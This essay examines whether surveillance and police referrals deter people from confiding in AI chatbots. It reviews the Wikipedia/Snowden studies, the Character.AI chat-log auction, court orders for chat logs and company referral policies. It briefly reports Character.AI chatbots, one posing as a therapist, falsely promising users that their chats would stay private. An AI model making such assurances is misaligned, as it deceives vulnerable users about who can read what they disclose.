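The provider would see the same drop in each case and might mistake it for a drop in danger. Evidence for one of these effects is only weak evidence for the others. For example, if people read fewer articles about terrorism, it doesn't follow that suicidal teenagers confide less.

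### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting huge amounts of internet data. Because so many people learned this at about the same time, researchers could compare what people did online before and after.

In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published the best-known comparison. It covers 48 English Wikipedia articles that match terrorism keywords on a list the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they had 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted this model to the monthly totals:

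views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. b is the trend before June 2013, c is the sudden jump or drop at that point, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. A chilling effect should make c negative, and a lasting one should make d negative too.

Average monthly views fell by 19%, and the model put the sudden drop at over 30%. But readers had rushed to the article on Hamas during two wars in Gaza, which distorted the trend. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and a rise of about 41,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 26,000. Penney ran the same model on other groups of articles for comparison:

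| Articles | Estimated drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism, without Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy worries | 26% |
| Domestic security | 19%, but could be chance |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2%, but could be chance |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Wikipedia as a whole lost 15% of its views, so Penney argues that at least 10 percentage points of the terrorism drop remain to be explained. Even that looks uncertain, because views of the domestic security articles fell 19%, only 7 points less than views of the most sensitive terrorism articles. The 19% drop could be chance or a real decline. After a correction for the dependence of each month's views on the previous month's, the gap widens, with drops of 25% for those terrorism articles and 7% for the domestic security articles. These figures come from separate models, and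 a direct test of the difference between the two groups would have been more convincing.

Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney treats this as a sign of avoidance, but 2.62 is below the midpoint of the scale.

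### The dispute over the Wikipedia figures

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, used Penney's analysis in a lawsuit against the NSA. The US Department of Justice then hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine it, so each analysis served one side of the case. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he found that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly views before May 2013. Even the combined total, excluding the article on Hamas, peaked in April.

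That timing suggests another cause. On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, and people looked up related subjects. The article on ammonium nitrate, an ingredient in some explosives, had about 138,000 views that month, nearly three times the average for March and May. As interest faded, views would have fallen in early summer even without Snowden's disclosures. Salzberg also found a significant reversal after moving the break in Penney's model to April or May. The model also didn't adjust for the season, although views tended to drop in summer. Summer months made up six of the 15 months after the disclosures but only three of the 17 before.

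*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) compared models with breaks in March, April, May and June by repeatedly leaving out a data point and checking the errors. The June model did best in 46 of 48 tests, and excluding the articles on ammonium nitrate and jihad made no difference. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) answered that Penney's own graphs showed views already falling in May, too early for the cause Penney proposed.

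Penney's test makes a June break more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the Boston bombing as the cause. If the bombing raised views in both April and May, the best-fitting break could still fall in June. The four articles that people rated most sensitive were about improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate. Views of these articles could have fallen because readers were afraid of the NSA, or because readers who looked them up in April after the bombing had lost interest by June.

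The claim of a lasting effect is weaker still. Salzberg found that views from 2015 to 2018 were often as high as before the disclosures. Penney objected that the later figures included views from mobile phones, but the original ones did not. Salzberg replied that the conclusion held after correcting for this. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), an otherwise admiring review, points out a related problem with the original figures. Readers were moving from desktop computers to phones, so desktop views were falling anyway.

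An appeals court ruled against Wikimedia in 2021 because the case risked exposing state secrets, without deciding which expert was right. The disclosures probably deterred some readers, since the most sensitive articles lost more views than the comparison groups. But 30% is much too high an estimate of the effect, and nobody has shown that the effect lasted.

### Google searches and a survey

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. People had rated how sensitive each term was, so the researchers could separate searches that might interest the government from those that would be embarrassing if a friend found out. Penney says sensitive searches fell by 5%, though one version of the paper reports a fall of about 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government.

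StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, says the study found a small but definite change in Americans' searches, and that tweets claiming they had stopped searching for forbidden words were a wild exaggeration. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "gender reassignment", although people abroad did. What people confide in an AI assistant is more like those searches than like "dirty bomb", so the American result is mildly reassuring about whether people in distress would hold back.

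Google publishes search volumes only as a relative index, so the missing searches can't be counted. Some users may also have moved to another search engine and kept looking up the same things. Sören Preibusch later studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides who its user is. Penney describes an immediate change in behaviour that "faded quickly".

People report far larger effects than these studies measured. In a survey Penney published in 2017, 78% of American internet users said that government surveillance made them more careful about what they said online, and those who knew more about the surveillance reported a stronger effect. It is easier to tell a researcher that you would be careful than to avoid a subject you want to know about.

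### Patients who hide suicidal thoughts

The evidence about people in distress comes mainly from health care. Julie Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed 26 adults who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a health service questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Some said their answer was true when they gave it. Others had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened to them, which can include being held in hospital.

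These interviews are much more direct evidence of the harm than page views are, because the people who kept quiet were in danger and a clinician was asking them directly. The interviews can't show how common concealment is, because the researchers chose patients whose questionnaires had missed the risk and could not interview anyone who had died. They also don't prove that honest answers would have prevented the attempts.

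The same fears could at first lead people to confide in an assistant. Someone who dreads an overreaction from a doctor may tell ChatGPT instead, expecting that nobody will react. A provider known to send police would lose that advantage with the people who most needed somewhere to confide. OpenAI's policy of not referring adults' self-harm cases to the police should reduce the fear, but only among users who know about it. Someone who has read that ChatGPT "reports people" may assume that it would report a wish to die as well as a threat to kill a colleague.

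### Chatbot users who expect a reader

*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people in South Korea who shared a chatbot account with relatives, friends, colleagues or strangers, using a survey of 245 people and interviews with 36. Anyone on a shared account can usually open the others' chats, and 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted doing so, even where the group had agreed not to look.

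Knowing this, people changed what they typed. One participant switched to more formal, polite language. Another wanted a fortune reading but hesitated to enter anything more personal than their job. Others deleted chats afterwards, used temporary chats or opened a separate free account for private questions.

A researcher who looked only at the shared account would conclude that its users had stopped asking private questions, when some had asked them in those separate accounts. The shared account would also give a false picture of its users' characters, because some participants wrote to impress. One polished the English in practice exercises because colleagues might read them. If people wrote for a provider's reviewers in the same way, a risk profile would partly measure how well they could present themselves, and a careful attacker might look calmer than a frightened teenager.

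The people watching in this study, such as a sister or a colleague, may well look at a chat but can do little worse than tease or judge the person who wrote it. A provider's reviewer can send the police, though they are unlikely to read any particular chat. Some participants preferred to share with strangers because they felt less exposed, which suggests that embarrassment in front of acquaintances was a large part of the problem. People might not feel that embarrassment about a reviewer they don't know. Song and colleagues also recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and don't report what share of users held back, so their study can show how people censor themselves but not how many do.

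No published experiment or usage data from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether people change what they tell an AI assistant after learning about police referrals. Claims that referrals have or have not silenced users are therefore extrapolations from other settings.

### Why many people keep confiding

There is good reason to doubt that people hold back much when they know they are watched. Researchers have often found that people who say they care about privacy still disclose a great deal, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Penney also cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online had little effect on people's behavior. But participants had some choice over whether to accept that exposure, so those who feared it most may have avoided it.

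Many ChatGPT users also kept talking about suicide after OpenAI publicly described its police referrals in August 2025. In October, the company estimated that more than a million users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But it published no comparable estimate from before August, so the figure can't show how many others had stopped.

Many users may also keep talking because they don't know who can read their chats. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, protected these chats as it would a talk with a therapist. They also assumed that a chatbot with human-like empathy had human-like accountability. They tended to think emotional disclosures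 needed less protection than financial or location data.

Kwesi and colleagues left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it. However, they accepted only people who used a chatbot for mental health at least monthly, which excluded anyone such worries had already driven away. The interviews also took place in August and September 2024, a year before OpenAI described its referrals.

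If ignorance explains much of the privacy paradox, continued disclosure is poor evidence that people accept the risk. The Lee County woman apparently didn't know that Anthropic's staff could read her messages, so she had no reason to hold back. Every widely reported arrest makes such ignorance less common. A provider could limit the chilling effect by keeping its policy obscure, but users would then confide in it under a false impression, which is worse than if they held back.

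However, fear can exceed the actual risk. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI referred only about one user in four million. Penney notes that Wikipedia readers had even less reason to fear prosecution, since there was little sign that anyone had been punished for reading an article. Penney suggests that some people avoid a subject because they don't want the state to label them as deviant. An honest notice that gave the number of referrals and explained what triggers them might therefore reassure some users as well as deter others.

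### What study would settle it

A provider could compare chats before and after a well-publicised arrest, but that comparison would have the same weakness as the Wikipedia study. News of the Tumbler Ridge attack, for instance, would have prompted people to ask ChatGPT about school shootings, and their interest would then have faded for reasons unrelated to the police.

Random assignment would avoid this. OpenAI could show one group of users a short, prominent and true notice that it may report threats against other people to the police. A second group would see the same notice with an added line explaining what happens when an adult talks about suicide. A third would see no new notice. The company would count how often each group as a whole raised suicidal thoughts, violence, lawful but sensitive subjects such as drug doses, and neutral subjects such as recipes. If disclosures of suicidal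 thoughts fell after the first notice but not the second, then people had kept silent partly because they misunderstood the policy, and adding the explanation would be an easy remedy.

Suppose that 0.15% of users would normally show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a week, as OpenAI estimated, and that the notice reduced this share by a twentieth. Each group would need about 4.2 million people for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of statistical significance. That is only about half a per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, but far more than any university could recruit. An outside panel of 10,000 people would include about 15 who showed such signs.

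The provider's data still wouldn't show whether people had the missing conversations somewhere else. Someone who stopped telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and told a friend instead might be better off. Independent researchers would need to follow a smaller group of volunteers across several services and ask whether they had found help elsewhere.

People might also lie about whether they hold back, but a list experiment can reduce the lying. Half the volunteers see a list of harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list plus "I have hidden suicidal thoughts from a chatbot because I feared the police". The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who have done this, without anyone having to admit it.

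Even a trial this large couldn't measure whether attackers move elsewhere. If one user in a million is planning serious violence, as in the invented example earlier, each group of 4.2 million contains about four of them. Evidence about attackers has to come from investigations after attacks, when police could check whether the person had stopped using one assistant, why, and what they used next. In one such case, Van Rootselaar went back to ChatGPT even after OpenAI had banned her.

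## Chat logs sold, subpoenaed and used for advertising

People can keep something from a chatbot because of how it might be used only if they foresee that use. Someone who confided in a chatbot in 2024 may have wondered whether an employee would read the chat, but probably didn't ask who would own it if the company went bankrupt. Since then, chats have been included in a bankruptcy auction, used for advertising, and involved in a copyright lawsuit and several criminal cases. Most of these uses have nothing to do with preventing violence or suicide, but they draw on the same kind of logs that providers scan for danger.

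### The Character.AI auction

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional characters, friends and therapists. Users talk to them for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Character.AI confirmed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It put its app, AI models and users' chats up for sale.

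On 13 November someone registered Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC in Delaware. The next day, Character.AI chose the new company's $10 million offer as the opening bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge approved the choice only on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

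*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's assurances about user consent and privacy in the signed contract would expire as soon as the sale closed. The contract also required a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's template contract omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set in October for a sale.

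By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the Character.AI asset sale. The sale involved more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to honour users' requests to delete their data (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026).

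The states also said the chats would come with the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company presumably created those scores to keep people safe, but a buyer could use them to find the most troubled users, and the contract has no rule to prevent this.

The legal dispute is about what Character.AI had promised. The states quote a line in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal data if someone bought the company. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while trying to sell its assets. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI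 chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a chatbot told users it would share nothing without their explicit permission. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes another chatbot, which posed as a therapist in a test by two consumer groups and promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". Users were far more likely to read these promises than the policy, though no lawyer had approved them.

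US law restricts a bankrupt company's sale of personal data if its policy forbids giving that data to an unconnected buyer. The sale must fit the policy, or a court must approve it after hearing from an independent privacy expert called an ombudsman. It was doubtful whether this safeguard covered a company whose policy allowed transfers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the court ordered an ombudsman anyway.

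Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User information would go to the buyer with the app so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The judge still has to approve both deals, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

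Character.AI objects to reports that it is selling data to a data buyer, and its objection is reasonable. Its customers typically spend two hours a day on the platform, and many would hate to lose their chats. A new owner that runs the same app for the same people would change much less than a data broker would. Excluding minors from the sale also meets one of the states' main demands.

The exclusion has gaps, though. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may count as an adult, and the announcement doesn't cover people who are adults now but wrote their chats as children. The buyer also gets the AI models, and Jones argues that the court should first find out what data the company used to build them. The announcement doesn't mention the risk scores.

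It is also unclear what the buyer could do next. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst Smalley interviewed, said the old privacy policy would bind the new owner unless users agreed to a change. The states read the contract the opposite way. The judge could settle this by writing the policy into the order approving the sale. Without such a term, people who wrote to a "therapist" would depend on the goodwill of a three-week-old company. The company is paying about $1.70 for each US account not registered to a minor, and that price includes the app and the models.

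### Adverts based on conversations

A solvent company can also find new uses for its logs. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and adverts they see on its platforms. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking, for example, may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month.

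MacRumors (2025) reports that users can block particular advertisers or limit some topics, but can only stop Meta from using their chats by not using its AI. Meta left the EU, the UK and South Korea out of the launch. It keeps accounts separate unless the user has linked them, so a chat on an unlinked WhatsApp account doesn't affect what that person sees on Instagram.

Meta says it does not use conversations about these topics to show people adverts:

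- religious views
- sexual orientation
- political views
- health
- racial or ethnic origin
- philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership

This promise covers adverts but not recommended posts and videos, so it is unclear whether a chat about depression could affect those. The list also leaves out debt, divorce, loneliness and violent thoughts. Meta's software has to recognise that a conversation is about health before it can exclude it, and some questions, such as which loose clothes to wear after surgery, are about both health and shopping.

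Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. For example, someone who asks Meta AI how to help a friend through a breakup is giving Meta information about that friend.

This does not fully fit Koops's definition of function creep, which requires the change to happen almost imperceptibly, because Meta made a clear decision and began notifying users ten weeks ahead. Still, notice without an opt-out gives people little choice. An unwanted advert for boots does hardly any harm, but advertising gives Meta a commercial reason to analyse conversations and keep what it learns. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and lets users switch off personalisation.

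### Deleted chats and a sample of 20 million

A court can override a provider's privacy rules during a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for the deletion. OpenAI objected that this broke its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered consumer accounts but not Enterprise and education customers. It stopped applying to new chats that September.

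In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI had proposed that number when the publishers wanted 120 million, but later asked to hand over only conversations relevant to the case. Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. He reasoned partly that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

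The publishers had a legitimate need for the logs because OpenAI could hardly expect them to accept its own selection of the evidence, and a protective order limits who can see them. But the users who wrote the conversations were not involved in the dispute and had no practical way to object. Removing their names also protects them less than it seems to. Saubestre warns that people often don't realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them. Even a single message that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job might be enough to identify someone.

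### Prompts as evidence

In October 2025 Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. A suspected administrator of child abuse websites had told an undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent about two prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, one of them a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. Agents asked OpenAI who had entered the prompts and what else that person had written.

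The prompts were harmless, and investigators seem to have identified the suspect mainly from personal details he gave the agent. Few people would object to this warrant, since a judge approved it and it concerned one suspect in a very serious crime. But police could also ask a company to identify everyone who had typed a certain question, and they already do something similar with search engines. In 2023 Colorado's supreme court let prosecutors use evidence from a warrant for Google's records of who had searched for an address before an arson attack there.

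Investigators can also get chats without asking the provider. Bradley Heppner, a finance executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to work on his defence after he received a grand jury subpoena. The FBI searched his home and took about 31 documents recording these chats, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). He argued that they were privileged, meaning that prosecutors had no right to read them.

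Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, rejected that argument. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) summarises the two main reasons. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because the chats were not confidential, and the protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply because no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude. The judge based the finding on confidentiality partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to disclose data to government authorities. Terms that allow a provider to warn the police can therefore weaken a user's claim to confidentiality in an unrelated case.

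The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that using AI for a legal matter does not automatically waive privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a Michigan court protected the ChatGPT use of a woman who had no lawyer and was preparing her own lawsuit. Heppner had lawyers but used Claude without their direction.

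### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests. Reports by OpenAI for the second half of 2024 and by OpenAI for the second half of 2025 show how quickly they have grown:

| Period | Account details and other non-content data | Chat content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

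Requests for content rose elevenfold between the first period and the last, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled. The requests are still very rare for a service with more than 900 million users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two content requests in the same six months, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both.

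OpenAI now seems to contact the police about users more often than the police ask it for chats, so police involvement no longer usually starts with a warrant. OpenAI received about 73 requests for content per quarter in the first half of 2026 and made more than 200 proactive referrals in the third quarter. These figures cover different periods, and a referral may not include the whole chat.

The table also omits US national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in broad ranges. The range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. The table doesn't include chats that police find on a suspect's own devices, as in Heppner's case, or civil cases, even though the order in the New York Times case covered 20 million conversations.

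### Schools, employers, insurers and immigration officers

Schools have used pupils' AI chats against them. In autumn 2025, a 13-year-old boy in DeLand, Florida, asked ChatGPT on a school device how to kill his friend in the middle of class. Gaggle's monitoring software flagged the question, and police arrested him. He said he had been trolling a friend who annoyed him. OpenAI didn't have to report the question because the school was already monitoring the device.

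Employers have similar access to work accounts. Companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise can export their staff's conversations for legal and compliance purposes, so an employee who uses a work account to ask about a health problem may be revealing it to the employer. Employers also seek chat logs in lawsuits. When Warner sued over alleged discrimination at work, the companies she was suing asked for the records of her AI use.

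A former employer, a divorcing spouse or an insurer could also ask the provider for the logs. OpenAI (2026) has a procedure for civil requests and says it will notify users before disclosing their data, where legally possible and appropriate. The Stored Communications Act normally stops the companies it covers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants. But Judge Corley doubted whether the act covers ChatGPT, and if other courts agree, its users could lose that protection.

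A life insurer might then seek a dead customer's chats to argue that he hid suicidal thoughts when he bought the policy. This is speculation based on what insurers already do with medical records. Visa officers already look at applicants' social media and might demand chat histories too, but that is also speculation. The 2025 warrant isn't evidence of it, because Homeland Security Investigations, though part of the US immigration enforcement agency, was investigating child abuse rather than anyone's right to stay in the country.

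### Four ways to limit reuse

Three conditions made most of these uses possible: the provider had kept the conversations, could link them to a person, and had written terms broad enough to cover purposes that users weren't thinking about. Each of the following remedies removes at least one of these conditions but has drawbacks.

Deletion is the simplest safeguard, because a chat that no longer exists can't be sold. But users rarely ask for it. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, or about one for every 400 people using ChatGPT weekly at the end of that year. The company completed over 98% of them at least in part. Automatic deletion would protect far more people than deletion on request.

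However, a court can suspend deletion, as Wang did. Deleting the provider's copy also would not have helped Heppner, whose copies were at home. Deletion can also destroy evidence against the provider. Adam Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had written to him from conversations on his devices. If those conversations had been deleted after a day, OpenAI might never have had to answer for them. A reasonable compromise would be for the provider to delete unflagged chats quickly and let users keep their own copies.

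**Purpose limitation** restricts what a company may do with the data it keeps. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not further process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person.

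A new owner would probably pass this test if it ran Character.AI as before, but would probably fail if it used the chats to find depressed people and sell them supplements. The rule therefore suits function creep better than a simple ban on transfers, which could take away an app people want to keep using.

The usual objection to the GDPR's purpose limitation rule is that the company writes the list of purposes itself. It can list advertising, research and safety from the start, and few users will notice. A vague phrase like "improving our services" shouldn't count as a specified purpose, but a regulator or user has to challenge it. The GDPR also lets governments make exceptions for fighting crime, so the rule gives little protection against a valid warrant. The GDPR generally doesn't cover an American using an American company's chatbot.

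**Processing that the provider can't read** relies less on promises, because a company that can't read a chat can't sell it, base adverts on it or give its text to the police. The user's device encrypts each message so that only a sealed part of a server can open it. The model runs inside that part, which keeps no readable copy of the message or the reply. Apple uses a system of this kind for some AI requests, and Meta built one for AI features in WhatsApp.

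Under this option, the company also can't see threats. OpenAI would have had no messages from Darren Zhou to send to the FBI, and nobody could have reviewed what ChatGPT was writing to Jesse Van Rootselaar. The model inside the sealed area could still refuse to help with an attack or suggest a crisis line, but if its safety training failed, the company might not find out. The more violence someone thinks referrals prevent, the more reason they have to reject this option, at least for general assistants.

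**A legal privilege for chats** would keep them out of court. Sam Altman argued for one in 2025, comparing conversations with an AI to those with a doctor or lawyer. US federal courts protect what patients tell a psychotherapist, because therapy depends on trust. Someone who tells ChatGPT the same things, perhaps because they can't afford a therapist, doesn't have that protection.

But unlike a therapist, a chatbot has no training, no licence to lose and no duties to a patient. A broad privilege would also protect fraudsters who planned their crimes with an assistant, and it could help providers hide their own failures. OpenAI has already tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed, and a privilege would have strengthened its argument unless only users and their families could invoke it. Privilege mainly controls what a court may use as evidence, so it would not stop a company from scanning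 chats, selling them or using them for advertising.

Lawmakers could limit the privilege to conversations in which someone seeks mental health help, with an exception for serious threats to others. That would cover the people with the strongest claim to it. But many chats switch between homework and despair, and if the two sides disagreed about which parts qualified, a judge would have to read the conversation to decide.

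## What six companies tell users about police referral

Bradley Heppner lost his claim to confidentiality partly because of a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that he may never have read. Even people who read such policies will struggle to learn when a company would send a chat to the police. In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues checked 27 public documents from six American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI) and xAI (Grok). No company named the facts it uses to decide whether to refer a chat, and none promised to tell users after reporting them.

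### Eight criteria for a justified referral

To assess the documents, the researchers first had to decide what would justify a referral. They borrowed mainly from three sets of US rules that allow someone to break confidentiality to prevent harm: HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists.

They classed each criterion as required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion can't be justified. One that fails a presumptive criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. Meeting a recommended criterion protects users better, but a referral can be justified without it.

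| Criterion | Strength | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules |
| 2. Harm is about to happen | Presumptive | All three, in some form |
| 3. Identifiable target | Presumptive | California's rules only |
| 4. A person decides, based on facts in the chat, and the company publishes which facts count | Required | The factual basis comes from all three; the researchers added human review and publication |
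| 5. Police hear only about risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | The researchers' proposal |
| 6. The company sends only the information needed | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| 7. Separate control over using the chat to punish its author | Recommended, for governments | US rules on addiction treatment records |
| 8. Notice before any referral | Required | HIPAA and general data protection principles |
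| 8. Notice after a referral | Recommended | The researchers' proposal |

All three sets of rules include imminence, which would normally make it required, but the researchers allow an exception because a strict rule would miss someone who describes buying a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date. The exception applies when the means and preparations are concrete and a person has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out.

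They also apply the criteria to invented cases. A user who writes "I want to kill them" in anger, with no means or preparation, should not be reported, but one who plans to use a knife he owns on a particular person tonight should be. If a user threatens to hurt his family and then kill himself, the police should hear about the danger to the family, and crisis services should handle the danger to him. That division would be hard to maintain, since officers who came to protect the family would also meet the suicidal man.

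These criteria are stricter than OpenAI's current rule. Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats in June 2025 reportedly named no target, and nothing public shows that they revealed concrete preparations. For cases that fall short of the exception, Cheon and colleagues recommend measures such as warnings, account restrictions and suggestions of counselling. OpenAI restricted her account, so it might well have followed the researchers' rule and still not told the police. The researchers acknowledge that requiring imminence has a drawback, but anyone who thinks OpenAI should have called the police in June will probably find their exception too narrow.

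By contrast, every referral by these six companies fails Criterion 4, a required test, because none of them publishes the facts that decide a referral. That includes OpenAI's report of Darren Zhou, which would be strange to call unjustified when it helped protect a woman he was stalking. Publishing the criteria makes more sense as a duty the company owes all its users than as a condition each referral must meet.

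### How the researchers read the documents

Three of the researchers read each company's documents and sorted what they found into categories ranging from a specific commitment to no mention. They left out criterion 7, which only a government can meet, and judged notice before a referral separately from notice after it, which made eight judgements per company and 48 in total.

All three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements (85%), and the majority view settled the other seven. As they point out, this shows that they applied their guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines are sound. Six of the 41 were also easy to agree on, because they were about notice after a referral, which no company mentioned. The evaluators agreed least about whether companies limit the information they send, and differed on three of the six companies. Evaluators who hadn't helped write the criteria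 would have been a better check.

### What each company discloses

This table uses the narrower reading of OpenAI's and Microsoft's documents:

| Company | What can lead to a disclosure | Who decides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Trained staff | Police |
| Microsoft | A danger of death or serious injury; a crime against Microsoft, its staff or its customers | Not stated | Police |
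| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Not stated | Police, government and others |
| Meta | Seven broad situations, including emergencies, fraud and "suspicious activity" | Not stated | Police, government and others |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | A need to protect rights, property or personal safety | Not stated | Not stated |

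OpenAI discloses the most of the six companies. It is the only one that describes the whole sequence from automated detection to a police report, and the only one that has said it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. But it has not published the "structured criteria" its investigators use, or promised to limit how much of a chat it sends the police.

In its terms, Anthropic reserves the right to report users "at our sole discretion". Its privacy policy requires a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary. Its policy on government requests mentions "imminent physical harm or death", but the researchers did not count this because they read it as covering only cases where officials ask first. If that policy also covers referrals, Anthropic has named imminent danger as one of several grounds for a report. The company may also be more careful in practice than its documents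 require. Human reviewers read the Lee County woman's messages before Anthropic contacted the police, but it doesn't promise users that a person will decide whether to report them.

Meta links detection to the police more clearly. It says it builds systems to detect harmful conduct and may contact law enforcement "based on our assessment", but it doesn't say whether a person or software makes that assessment. Elsewhere it says its review of AI chats may be automated or human. A Meta AI user therefore can't tell whether software alone could send a chat to the police.

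Google says that human reviewers read some Gemini chats, but doesn't link these reviews to its decisions to disclose information. xAI says it may disclose information to keep itself, its customers or anyone else safe. It doesn't say what a user would have to write to be reported, or even that it must believe a disclosure is necessary.

### When the notice and the privacy policy disagree

OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents counts. In its April 2026 safety notice, the company describes only referrals for planned violence against others. But in its US privacy policy, updated that September, it reserves the right to share personal data with governments to protect its own rights or property, or if it decides that a user has broken its terms or the law.

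Suppose a ChatGPT user describes cheating on his taxes. He isn't about to hurt anyone, so the safety notice gives OpenAI no reason to report him. But the privacy policy would still allow OpenAI to send the chat to the tax authorities unless a law prevented it.

The three evaluators first took the broad clauses to set how widely companies could refer users to police. They then decided that a provision specifically about referral should override a general one, and reconsidered the seven judgements this affected. They had first judged that OpenAI had not narrowed its referrals at all, but now judged that it had limited them to imminent physical danger to others. The researchers report both readings. If the broad clauses prevail, none of the six companies has limited referrals in this way.

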